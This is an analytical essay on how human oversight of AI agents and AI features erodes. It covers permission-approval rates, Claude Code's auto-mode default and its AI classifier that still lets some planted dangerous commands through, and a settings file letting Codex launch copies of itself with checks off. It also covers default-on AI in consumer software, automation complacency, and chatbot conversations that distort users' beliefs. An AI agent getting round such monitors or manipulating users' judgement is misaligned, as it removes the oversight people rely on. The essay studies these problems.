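Users approved a growing share of the requests that still reached them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported an approval rate of 93%, and in August Anthropic reported 97%. Anthropic did not describe the sample behind either figure, and users would approve more requests from a better agent. But the spread of standing permissions should have lowered the rate, because they remove routine requests and leave a larger share of doubtful ones.

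Amazon's figures for its coding agent, Kiro, are almost the same. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in one week Kiro's command-line version asked permission before 15.8% of actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests.

Users who read every request carefully could still approve this many, since nearly all requests are safe. Settings files are more informative because they show what users no longer want to be asked about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let Claude Code run some shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer) without asking. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a rule like the developer's `python` one, which permits nearly as much. If those are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, then almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one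 that allows practically anything. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about a quarter of all active users wrote a rule that broad.

The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. If the mix of users stayed the same, roughly 2% of those without a rule were writing their first one each week, or more if some users were deleting theirs. Anthropic did not report how many rules users deleted, so the deletion rate is unknown.

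Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is a weak measure because it counts someone who clicked once, for one command in one project, the same as someone who never sees a prompt. More strikingly, 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off altogether, compared with 13.4% for Kiro.

At least some of this seems deliberate. The option that starts Claude Code without prompts is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which a user is unlikely to type by accident. But a user can also make this mode the default in a settings file, so that one decision covers every later session.

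People who know these tools well take the same shortcuts. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let its coding agent, Codex, run every command beginning with `python` without approval. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off. Staff at an AI company are unlikely to have set such rules only because they didn't know what the rules permitted.

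### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues asked developers how closely they checked an agent's actions before approving them and how carefully they reviewed its code. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. The difference is small enough to be chance. Reviewing the code afterwards does not make up for approving actions without checking them closely, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

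Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve requests with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. This counts against the idea that oversight has only changed form, at least when the danger comes from the agent's actions rather than the code it writes. Still, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

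Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review: 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. Most of the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and click through more requests.

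How much freedom developers gave their agents also depended much more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security explained only 2%. Developers who decided case by case would presumably vary the freedom more by activity. The remaining 70% could include some of these decisions, because it covers differences in how individual developers treat particular activities.

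All of this is self-reported by people recruited through social media and a paid survey panel, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates for developers in general. The comparison between careful and less careful code reviewers is more trustworthy because both groups answered the same questions.

### From an option to the default

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option, in which an AI reviewer can block dangerous actions. Anthropic aimed it at people who had been running Claude Code with no checks, for whom any check was an improvement. Anthropic wrote that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who approved every action carefully.

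On 14 August, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Large organisations and customers of cloud platforms kept the old default a little longer, but on 28 September *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described auto mode as the general default. Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations set up to meet American health-privacy rules, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

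The change moved users who had never chosen a starting mode to auto mode and showed them a notice. Users who had chosen a different mode kept it, and many were asked once whether to switch. As a result, people who had made "no prompts" their standard setting, the group auto mode was first meant for, stayed without a check unless they agreed to the change. People who were approving actions by hand only because that was Claude Code's default were switched without having to agree.

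The interface also steers users into auto mode more than out of it. Many permission requests offer the switch, and when Claude presents a plan, the first option is usually to accept it and continue in auto mode. Users can switch back with one key combination, and the status bar shows the current mode. To make manual approval permanent in the terminal, a user edits a settings file, where the value for manual approval is still `default` because it used to be the default mode.

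### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is its trial with planted dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

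The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that the testers let through and missed only six that they refused. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the automatic check.

The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, and it is the most direct measurement of it in a coding agent. The evidence would be more convincing if the dangerous request came at a random point, but Anthropic does not say whether it did. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

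Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving without reading from other software. They may also have had no reason to care, since the files weren't theirs and they would lose nothing if they made a mistake. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read each command. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know they're being watched.

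Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it designed the comparison around its own product and lists longer unattended runs among the benefits of the new default. But the gap is wide enough to remain even after a large allowance for bias. If real developers caught four times the share that these testers did, they would still catch only 54%.

An independent experiment found that people did about as well on a very different task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no professional software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6%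 of those seven actions. Nearly everyone allowed one of them, a phone call to confirm a flight, and the 34 participants refused 68% of the other six.

The two experiments measure slightly different things. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language and answered only 18 requests, more than a third of which were doubtful. Some of the actions, like buying $12 of travel insurance, were also a matter of taste. But the result shows that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on what people notice when a program asks them for permission.

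Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode had more serious incidents per session overall. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. The manual sessions would then include about six serious incidents and the auto mode sessions about seven, so auto mode would be slightly worse per session despite its lower percentage. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would be much better. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

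### Users do reject plans

The same users who refuse 3% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they still supervise the agent to some extent. Claude presents each plan once, in ordinary language, when changing it takes little work. A permission request may be the fortieth that the user has seen that day.

The contrast between the rejection rates for plans and commands exaggerates the difference in users' attention. Unsuitable plans are much more common than dangerous commands, so a user who read both carefully would still reject more plans. Users can also answer a plan with "No, keep planning" and say what to change, and many of the 39% are probably revision requests of this kind, though these still require the user to read the plan.

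Rejecting plans fits a wider division of labour, in which people mostly decide what to do and the agent mostly decides how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only about 20% of those on how to do it. Experts let the agent do more on each instruction, about 12 actions compared with five for novices. Sessions by people of at least intermediate expertise succeeded about twice as often by the study's strictest measure. This pattern looks more like delegation than neglect, although Claude itself rated both expertise and success from the transcripts.

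Approving an agent's plan does not prevent harm that arises while the agent carries it out, even if the plan is good. For example, a user can approve a sensible plan to tidy up old files and never see the command that deletes the wrong folder.

### What other companies chose

OpenAI and Amazon describe the problem in nearly the same terms as Anthropic. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that frequent requests drive users to remove all limits, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. Giri and Raina write that many users of Amazon's Kiro turned approvals off after enough interruptions. Both companies also built an automatic reviewer. Neither has made it the general default, according to Kiro's November 2026 announcement and OpenAI's *权限*, its Chinese-language permissions page.

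| Product | Who decides by default | How to get an automatic reviewer | How to remove the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The automatic reviewer | Already on | Start with prompts off |
| ChatGPT desktop app | The user, when the agent wants to use the internet or leave its workspace | Enable it in settings, then select it | Enable full access in settings, then select it |
| Kiro | The user, for many actions that no rule covers | Turn on "Approve for me" (paid users) | Turn on `trust-all-tools` |

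OpenAI's default leaves approval to the user, but the agent may edit files and run routine commands in its workspace without asking. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside such limits. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but with the automatic reviewer on, only three did.

OpenAI has also removed a stricter option from Codex, a policy for unfamiliar projects that required users to approve every command that changed anything, even when other limits already applied. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), OpenAI retired the policy on 20 August 2026, six days after Claude Code's new default took effect. Claude Code users can still return to manual approval.

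### A repair, or a habit turned into a reason

Anthropic set out to show that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and for typical Claude Code users it probably is. Manual approval had become mostly a formality for people with a broad `python` rule and for people who approved without reading. The new default gave them a check that stops most dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who has long warned about the security of coding agents, agreed that constant requests for confirmation will not make people behave safely. He also noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's other security results.

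But the average user was clicking through prompts that Anthropic had designed. The old default asked about most edits, commands and network requests, and users who get that many harmless questions learn to stop reading them. The company can then cite their inattention as a reason to stop asking. If each new default is always compared with what users currently do, every decline in their attention makes it easier to justify reducing their role further.

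If that argument is right, Anthropic should have asked users less often and about more important things, since the figures on plans suggest that users will engage with a question worth answering. There isn't much evidence that this would have been enough. OpenAI's agent already asks mainly before acting outside its workspace, and Trębacz and colleagues still report users who approve requests without understanding them. In another of Yan's groups, an automatic reviewer handled the routine actions and passed only ten of 18 requests on to participants, including all seven that went too far. These participants refused those seven 53.9% of the time, no better than the people who answered every request. Willison prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

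The habit is also weak evidence of what users wanted. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and deadlines, and that a tool should not treat it as a wish to have the same decision made automatically. In their survey, 22.4% of those who answered the permission questions said they refuse blanket permission and prefer a request each time. The new default removes those requests, though these users can restore them in a second if they notice the change. Vonk (2026) had chosen auto mode for himself in June and was content with it, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* he considered the August change different because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

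Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on. Under the old default, a developer would have seen an approval request before such a change unless a standing rule covered it. To get that request now, they have to remember to switch modes first or set a rule that requires it.

### Beyond programmers

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the figures it published, including the 13.6%, apply only to Claude Code.

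The case for the change is weaker outside programming. Nobody has shown that people who let an assistant handle their email or travel had stopped reading its requests. Half of Claude Code users have a standing shell rule, but that isn't evidence about people who have never used a shell. Yan's participants resemble this group much more than Anthropic's testers do, and they refused most of the actions that nobody had asked for. Eighteen requests in one sitting can't show whether they would keep refusing them after a few months, and by then most people on the new default will no longer be getting the requests.

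## AI features that arrive switched on, and what happened when users objected

People install Claude Code because they want an AI agent, but many others first encounter AI when an update they did not ask for adds it to a word processor, browser or photo app they have used for years. They did not approve any requests or choose a starting mode, so any loss of control begins with the company's decision. Their options then depend on how easy the company makes it to refuse.

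Companies often add AI to such products in stages. They offer it as an extra, switch it on for everybody, display it prominently, and later make it hard to avoid. Google Search has reached the later stages. Singh (2026), in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI*, complains of having to scroll past an AI summary to reach a website, and notes that Google pointed one user who wanted search without AI to a rival, DuckDuckGo. Other companies have been more restrained. When Apple first released AI features for the iPhone, people had to turn them on in settings, and the note-taking app Obsidian leaves AI to optional add-ons.

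Many AI tools also collect data on how people use them unless they opt out, according to *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

### How Copilot entered Microsoft 365

Microsoft's office subscription is the best-documented example, because a regulator has reconstructed what happened. Microsoft launched its AI assistant, Copilot, for consumers in 2023. On 31 October 2024 it added Copilot to the Personal and Family plans in Australia, which include Word, Excel and Outlook, and in January 2025 it did the same worldwide. Subscribers then paid more from their next renewal. In Australia, the annual price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and that of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. These details come from *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the October 2025 announcement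 by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) that it was suing Microsoft.

According to The Next Web's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026), Microsoft also added Copilot free in the middle of British customers' subscriptions, then moved them to a more expensive plan at renewal unless they opted out. The Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it. Some subscribers may have come to like Copilot before they had to pay for it, as some people did with Bing after being paid to use it.

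The cheaper plan, called Classic, kept the existing apps at the old price without Copilot. Microsoft sent Australian subscribers two emails and published a blog post about the change, and none of them mentioned Classic. To find it, a subscriber had to select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million Australians into thinking they had to accept Copilot and the new price or cancel.

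According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Maddocks, Microsoft admits that the emails and the post left out Classic. It argues that new features are the essence of a software subscription. It describes Classic as a "retention offer" for people who were already leaving, a plan that would get no further AI updates and would eventually end. It also points to a blog post and a support article from January 2025 that did mention the plan. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with its main arguments, because a message that sets out someone's choices can mislead by leaving out the cheapest one. As of July 2026, the court had not decided the case.

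Subscribers did turn on automatic renewal themselves. In an ACCC example, someone does so when buying a subscription in April 2024, and a year later Microsoft relies on that permission to charge 45% more for a product that now includes an AI assistant. As in the hypothesis, the subscriber gave permission once and never reviewed it. But carelessness explains little of the result, because a subscriber who read both emails closely would have learned about the new price but not about Classic. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these people had the power to change what happened but did not know enough about the situation.

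Users lost mostly money and choice. An assistant in Word is far less dangerous than an agent that runs commands. Maddocks mentions a setting for disabling Copilot from January 2025, so a user could have turned Copilot off and kept paying for it.

### Why so few people turned off AI in Firefox

Mozilla, Firefox's maker, made AI features much easier to refuse. Its new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, faced a backlash in December 2025 after he talked about bringing AI into the browser. According to Thurrott's *Firefox 148 Arrives with AI Kill Switch*, he promised that Firefox would have an AI "kill switch". Mozilla announced the details in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* on 2 February 2026, and the switch arrived with Firefox 148 later that month.

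The new settings page covers translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, tab grouping, link previews and a chatbot in the sidebar. Users can turn these off individually or block them all, along with any generative AI features that Mozilla adds later. Blocking also stops pop-ups about AI, and Mozilla promises that updates won't reset the choice.

Enzor-DeMeo (2026) reports in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that in the following months about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features.

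Interpreting these figures requires knowing Firefox's default settings, and reports of them differ. Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026) describes AI as blocked until the user opts in, and heise online's *Firefox 148 brings central AI control and new web standards* also describes the blocking switch as on by default. Mozilla's announcement describes blocking as something the user turns on, which fits Enzor-DeMeo's account better, since people can't turn off what is already off. The confusion may come from heise online's distinction between features that are "Available", meaning visible and ready to use, and those that are "Enabled". People have little reason to look for a switch to block a chatbot that does nothing until they open it.

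The simplest reading is that most users are content, and the choices of those who used the new page give this some support. If the 1% and the 3% are separate groups, three quarters of those who changed anything kept some of the AI. Enzor-DeMeo also says that users were more likely to turn off features that seemed close to generative AI, and that most people found translation and similar features valuable. These users seem to have judged the features one by one, but their choices don't show whether the 96% who changed nothing are content.

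Most of that 96% may never have looked at the setting. In the search-engine experiment, about a third of users never paid attention to their default. If the same were true of Firefox, the 1% who blocked everything would come from the attentive two thirds, and about 1.5% of all users would want no AI. Inattention would have to be far more common to hide widespread dislike. If 20% of users would rather have no AI at all, for example, only one in 20 of them acted on it.

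Users may have missed the AI controls, because a new page in a browser's settings is easier to miss than a search engine. The most useful missing figure is the share of users who opened the page. The 1% of users who blocked all AI would be half of those who opened it if 2% did, but only one in 50 if 50% did.

Another possibility is that the objectors are few but vocal. In a reader poll in Singh's article, 64% wanted fewer AI features and 2% wanted more, but only 104 people voted, and readers of an article about avoiding AI are hardly typical. Some of the strongest objectors may also have left Firefox before the switch existed. A former Mozilla employee who writes at hidde.blog and finds the Firefox features fairly sensible was already using a version of the browser from which other developers had removed the AI. If Mozilla counts users through data that their browsers send back, it will miss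 people who turned that reporting off, and they are probably more likely than average to dislike AI.

Enzor-DeMeo prefers to think that the option matters even to people who don't use it, and concludes that having a way out is "the most important thing". This is plausible, particularly because the switch also covers future features, and someone who likes translation today may want to block something else next year. But the usage figures can't confirm it, because they would look the same whether people valued the switch highly or had never heard of it. Evidence that people who knew about the switch trusted Firefox more or were less likely to leave would support his claim better, but the essay offers none.

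Enzor-DeMeo himself warns against taking the 1% as a sign that people like AI. He cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used AI chatbots, up from a third two years earlier, while 59% were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must use chatbots without that confidence. As with the privacy paradox, a general attitude is a poor guide to a particular choice, such as whether to let Firefox translate a web page. The survey covers only American adults, while people use Firefox all over the world, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 96% are content.

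### Three days of AI images from Instagram

On 7 July 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, launched an image generator called Muse Image. *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts* (Miller, 2026) describes a feature that let people create images from a public Instagram account by mentioning the account's name. Meta included every public account unless its owner opted out.

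Users posted warnings and instructions for opting out. SAG-AFTRA, the union for American film and television actors, urged its members to change their settings. On 10 July Meta withdrew the feature but kept the image generator. It said it had meant to give people control over the use of their public content but that the feature "missed the mark" (Veiga, 2026, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*). Meta described the feature as no longer available, which sounds more final than a pause, but the statement does not rule out a new version.

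Many of the people at risk had never used Muse Image. They had made their accounts public, perhaps years earlier, so that others could see their photos, and Meta treated that choice as permission to make new pictures from those photos. The company had done something similar in 2010, when it turned Facebook users' hometowns and schools into links to public pages. But this time people could more easily imagine the harm, which was a stranger making a fake image of them. The account owners also got nothing in return, and opting out would have done nothing about images that someone had already made and saved.

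### Did complaints change Microsoft Teams?

Also in July 2026, several technology sites reported that Microsoft had backed down over AI in Teams, its program for online meetings. A typical headline was "Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt" (Moore, 2026). Microsoft was adding a button to turn AI on and off during a meeting. Notebookcheck attributed the change to frustration with Facilitator, an AI assistant that listens to meetings and makes unprompted suggestions.

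The dates don't fit this story well. Microsoft (2026) told administrators about the button on 22 May, about six weeks before the reports of a revolt. It had planned an earlier version of the control for September 2025, according to its *Copilot in Teams meetings* (2025). The complaint best matches Facilitator's ability to notice an unanswered question and post an answer unprompted, which Microsoft did not announce until 29 June. In that notice, since updated, Microsoft (2026) says that someone has to add Facilitator to each meeting by hand, and that it now expects to release the ability in February 2027. People may well have complained about AI in meetings before May, and Microsoft may have listened. But the button looks more like a planned feature that the press reported later than a reversal.

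The button also gives users less control than they might expect from the headlines. Only organisers and presenters with the right licence can use it, so an ordinary participant who objects can see that the AI is on but has to ask someone else to stop it. Turning the AI off also turns off recording and transcription. If the employer allows it, starting a transcript automatically turns the AI on, so people who have long used transcripts to record what was said now start an AI assistant too. Microsoft postponed the release several times, from June to the second half of September.

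### What made companies give way

Microsoft made its clearest concession over the Australian subscriptions. On 6 November 2025, less than two weeks after the ACCC sued, it apologised and emailed subscribers about Classic (Microsoft, 2025). Anyone who switched to it by 31 December would be refunded the difference in price, counted from their first renewal after 30 November 2024. *Microsoft’s Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action* (Willing, 2025) reported faults in the refund process the same day.

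| Case | What people noticed | Who objected | What the company did | Is the AI still the default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 in Australia | A higher bill | Customers, then a regulator | Apologised, and refunded those who switched | Yes |
| Firefox | The chief executive's plans | Users | Added a switch for all AI features | Yes, though some features wait until used |
| Instagram images | Their photos in an AI tool | Users and a union | Withdrew the feature | No |
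| Teams meetings | AI in their meetings | Users, according to press reports | Announced a button for some hosts | Yes, when someone starts a transcript |

In every case, people could see the change, or at least read about it, before they objected. An organised group helped in two cases, but Mozilla responded to many annoyed users without one. Mozilla may be unusually sensitive to such complaints because it markets itself as the browser that gives people a choice.

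A lawsuit wasn't always necessary, but it seems to have mattered a great deal for Microsoft 365. Microsoft made much the same change around the world but limited this refund to Australia, where it faced a maximum penalty of at least A$50 million for each breach. In New Zealand, the regulator chose not to investigate after the consumer group Consumer NZ complained about the same practice. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation in June 2026, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed on 27 July. It has made no finding and plans its next update by the end of 2026, according to its public page on the investigation, *Microsoft* (2026).

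These cases can't show how often objecting works, because they all attracted attention. Users don't object to features they haven't noticed, and most complaints that companies ignore never make the news.

Meta stopped using people's accounts whether or not they had heard about the feature, while Microsoft and Mozilla mostly added or advertised a way to opt out. Microsoft's refund email told Australians that if they wanted to keep Copilot, "no action is needed", so a subscriber who never opened the email went on paying the higher price. If a third of the 2.7 million ignored it, the same share that was inattentive in the search-engine experiment, about 900,000 people would have kept paying, though some of them would have wanted Copilot anyway.

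Meta may have gone further than Microsoft because it had less to lose. The Instagram feature was three days old, and few people had come to depend on it. The extra A$40 or A$50 a year that Microsoft charged each Australian on an annual plan would total more than A$100 million a year if all 2.7 million paid it.

Ways to avoid AI features may not last, either. Microsoft says that its Classic plan may not receive new features and that subscribers must keep automatic renewal on to stay on it. Users may also find it hard to tell what a switch covers. In October 2026, Microsoft was testing a switch in its Edge browser for AI that runs on the user's own computer, but Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI*, found it unclear exactly what the switch would turn off.

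Still, a few attentive users can sometimes win back control for everyone. The ACCC says that reports from consumers, some of whom had found the Classic plan by starting to cancel, were critical in alerting it to the plan. The users who complained about Instagram protected millions of account owners who may never have opened their settings. The simple model of relaxed and restored permissions misses this effect because it assumes each user acts alone. When a change is visible enough for users to protest, and a protest can change the default for everyone, it is less worrying that few people reverse the change individually.

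## How reviewers lose attention and skill, and what restores them

A user who regains the right to approve an agent's actions still has to notice when one of them is wrong. This can get harder even if no setting changes, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails and get worse at work they no longer do themselves. Nobody asks users to accept either change, so they can lose effective control without making any choice.

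### The ironies of automation

The classic explanation is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider its operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. These tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced plant operator adjusts a process with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged an adjustment. Failures often call for unusual actions, which require better than average skill from an operator who is out of practice.

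The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that knowledge, as does a developer who turns from other work to answer an agent's request.

Even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge concludes that an automatic alarm has to do this job, but then asks who will notice when the alarm itself stops working. Claude Code's auto mode similarly uses a classifier to watch for dangerous commands, and a developer who has never seen the classifier miss anything has little reason to keep checking.

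The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get no practice from ordinary work. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once done the job by hand. Developers who learned to program before coding agents existed are in the same position now. The paper gives reasons to expect skills to decline but few figures, so we can't estimate from it how large or fast the decline is.

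### Attention and skill

Complacency means checking a system less because it seems reliable. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and list workload and the machine's reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. Complacency can appear within hours, and seems to have done so in Anthropic's trial, where testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. People lose skill more slowly, probably over months.

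Warning reviewers is one way to tell complacency from lost skill. Suppose developers learn that one of the next ten changes contains a serious bug. Those who were merely complacent will now read carefully and probably find it, while those who have lost the skill will still miss it, however carefully they read. A night's sleep may restore their attention but not their skill. Complacency can also erode skill, because someone who approves code unread for a year misses a year of practice at finding bugs.

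### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, the system was on some days and off others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

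*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before doctors began using an AI system and in a three-month period afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The fall of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

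These results look more like a loss of attention than the "deskilling" in the paper's title. The researchers suggest that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. To rule out other causes of change over time, they also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. If so, AI is also unlikely to have destroyed those skills in that time. The doctors also kept practising, since they did 47% of the later examinations without AI.

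The AI may not have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, and that a heavier workload could have made doctors less thorough. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown less than the number of these examinations did, but their patients may have changed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The clinics' data did not include how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

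The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. In a randomised trial, this AI system raised detection by about 20%. The same gain would have taken the clinics' original rate from 28.4% to roughly 34%, but their actual rate with AI on was 25.3%. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection whether the AI was on or off. Complacency could too, if doctors also searched less carefully with the AI on. An eye-tracking experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that people moved their eyes less when using this kind of AI. But the clinic study can't separate these explanations.

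The fall also seems to have been mostly in less serious growths. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, though these are too rare for a reliable comparison.

### What happened when the AI was taken away

A Norwegian trial followed doctors through three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors. They counted the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across:

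| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Afterwards, they performed about as well as they had before using it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. They had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, but the trial was too small to rule out a lasting drop of about five percentage points.

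The two studies are compatible. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone, as one would expect of complacency. However, the experienced doctors in their study got no measurable benefit from the AI, and if they had mostly ignored it, they had no reliance to recover from.

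Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although the doctors may have been improving for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not show how large or lasting the effects are.

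Even if the Polish fall was real, it can be read more favourably. In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about what they find. This would be delegation, in the sense used for AI agents, if the doctors chose it knowingly. Van de Sande and colleagues add that it becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In reply to this and other letters, the Polish team called its work "hypothesis-generating".

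A health system could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if patients did better overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. But the same review also describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. A hospital that measures only how its doctors normally perform with AI would miss this weakness.

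### Users who hand over their judgement

The doctors in these studies made the final decision themselves, but some chatbot users seem to leave it to the AI. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers had Claude check 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that they could distort users' beliefs, moral judgements or actions. In one pattern, users asked what to write to a romantic partner, got a complete message with instructions on when to send it, and came back for the next one.

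Severe cases were rare, but about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for this kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values. Some who had sent messages written by the AI regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these figures minimums, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

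The study offers mixed support for the idea that users lose control gradually. Users who handed over moral judgements or actions usually did so to about the same degree throughout a conversation, but distorted beliefs usually grew. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential for harm also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not explain the increase, which may reflect a change in who gave ratings. Because they examined each conversation separately, they don't know whether any individual handed over more as time went on.

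*Who's in Charge?* treats the loss of a skill as a loss of control only if the person needs that skill to understand what is happening or to act on their values. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill but, in the paper's view, is no less in control. By this standard, a developer loses little control by forgetting how to write a sorting algorithm but a lot by losing the ability to recognise a dangerous command.

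Users' ratings are a poor warning of these problems because they tend to fall only when users notice the harm. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than average, even when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their values, and many of those users said they regretted it.

### When approvals become training data

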